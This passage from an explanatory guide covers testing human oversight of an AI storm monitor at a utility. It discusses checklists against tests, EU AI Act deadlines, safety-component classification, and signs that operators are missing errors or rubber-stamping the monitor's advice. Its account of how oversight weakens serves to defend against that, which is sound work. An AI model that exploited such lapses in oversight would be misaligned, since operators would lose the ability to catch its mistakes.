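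Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with tests of whether overseers detect errors and intervene. Checklists are cheap, but a system can pass one even if its oversight doesn't work. Tests provide evidence of whether oversight works, but they require specialists and money. Their results may also not carry over to another setting, and it is unclear how often to repeat them. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when the checklist leaves doubt. They also note that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. For a monitor that can black out a district, the stronger policy is to always test, and to use the checklist to decide whether the system is ready for testing.

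In 2025, European and international bodies were still drafting the relevant standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties, cites the late preparation of standards as one of its reasons. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a guideline on Article 14. For now, a utility should expect to choose its own test and pass mark, and to write down its reasons before seeing the results.

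The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

The storm monitor might not be covered. The same regulation narrows the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether certain systems count as high-risk. The provider must intend the component to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and systems that solely assist users or improve efficiency don't qualify. A vendor could describe the monitor as a convenience for operators, while the utility relies on it to keep a hospital supplied. The utility should test the monitor however it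 is classified, because the operator needs the same protection from its mistakes.

### Signs that the interface needs a redesign

A successful test before launch doesn't settle the matter, because operators' habits, the monitor and the grid all change. Faas and colleagues note that overseeing an AI system for long periods can become monotonous, which a two-hour session is unlikely to reveal. These signs should prompt a review:

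- **Operators catch fewer planted errors.** If they caught 65% before launch and now catch eight or fewer of 20, chance alone would explain a result that bad only about 2% of the time.
- **They answer faster than they can read.** An approval within four seconds of a long prompt means that the operator skipped most of it.
- **They reject more good advice.** A rise from 1% to 5% suggests that they have stopped trusting the monitor.
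- **They answer later.** If the typical time left falls from three minutes to one, the next complication will push some decisions past the deadline.
- **They work around the screen.** Handwritten lists of open decisions, or regular phone calls to check the same figure, show what the prompt lacks.
- **They hear from customers about faults the monitor had logged.** The filter is withholding too much.
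- **The misses are alike.** If most involve old readings, the designer should change how the prompt shows the age of a reading.

A low number of rejections isn't one of these warning signs. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article by a software executive in The Business Times, makes a similar point about banks, where a checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene. An update to the monitor calls for a new test even without warning signs, because the new version may make mistakes that operators haven't learned to recognise.

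A redesign takes months, and the operator has to work in the meantime. If she is missing errors in one kind of decision, the utility can return that decision the same day to a status display with options. If the missed errors could kill someone, the utility should also block the action at the breaker until a person on site confirms that it is safe.
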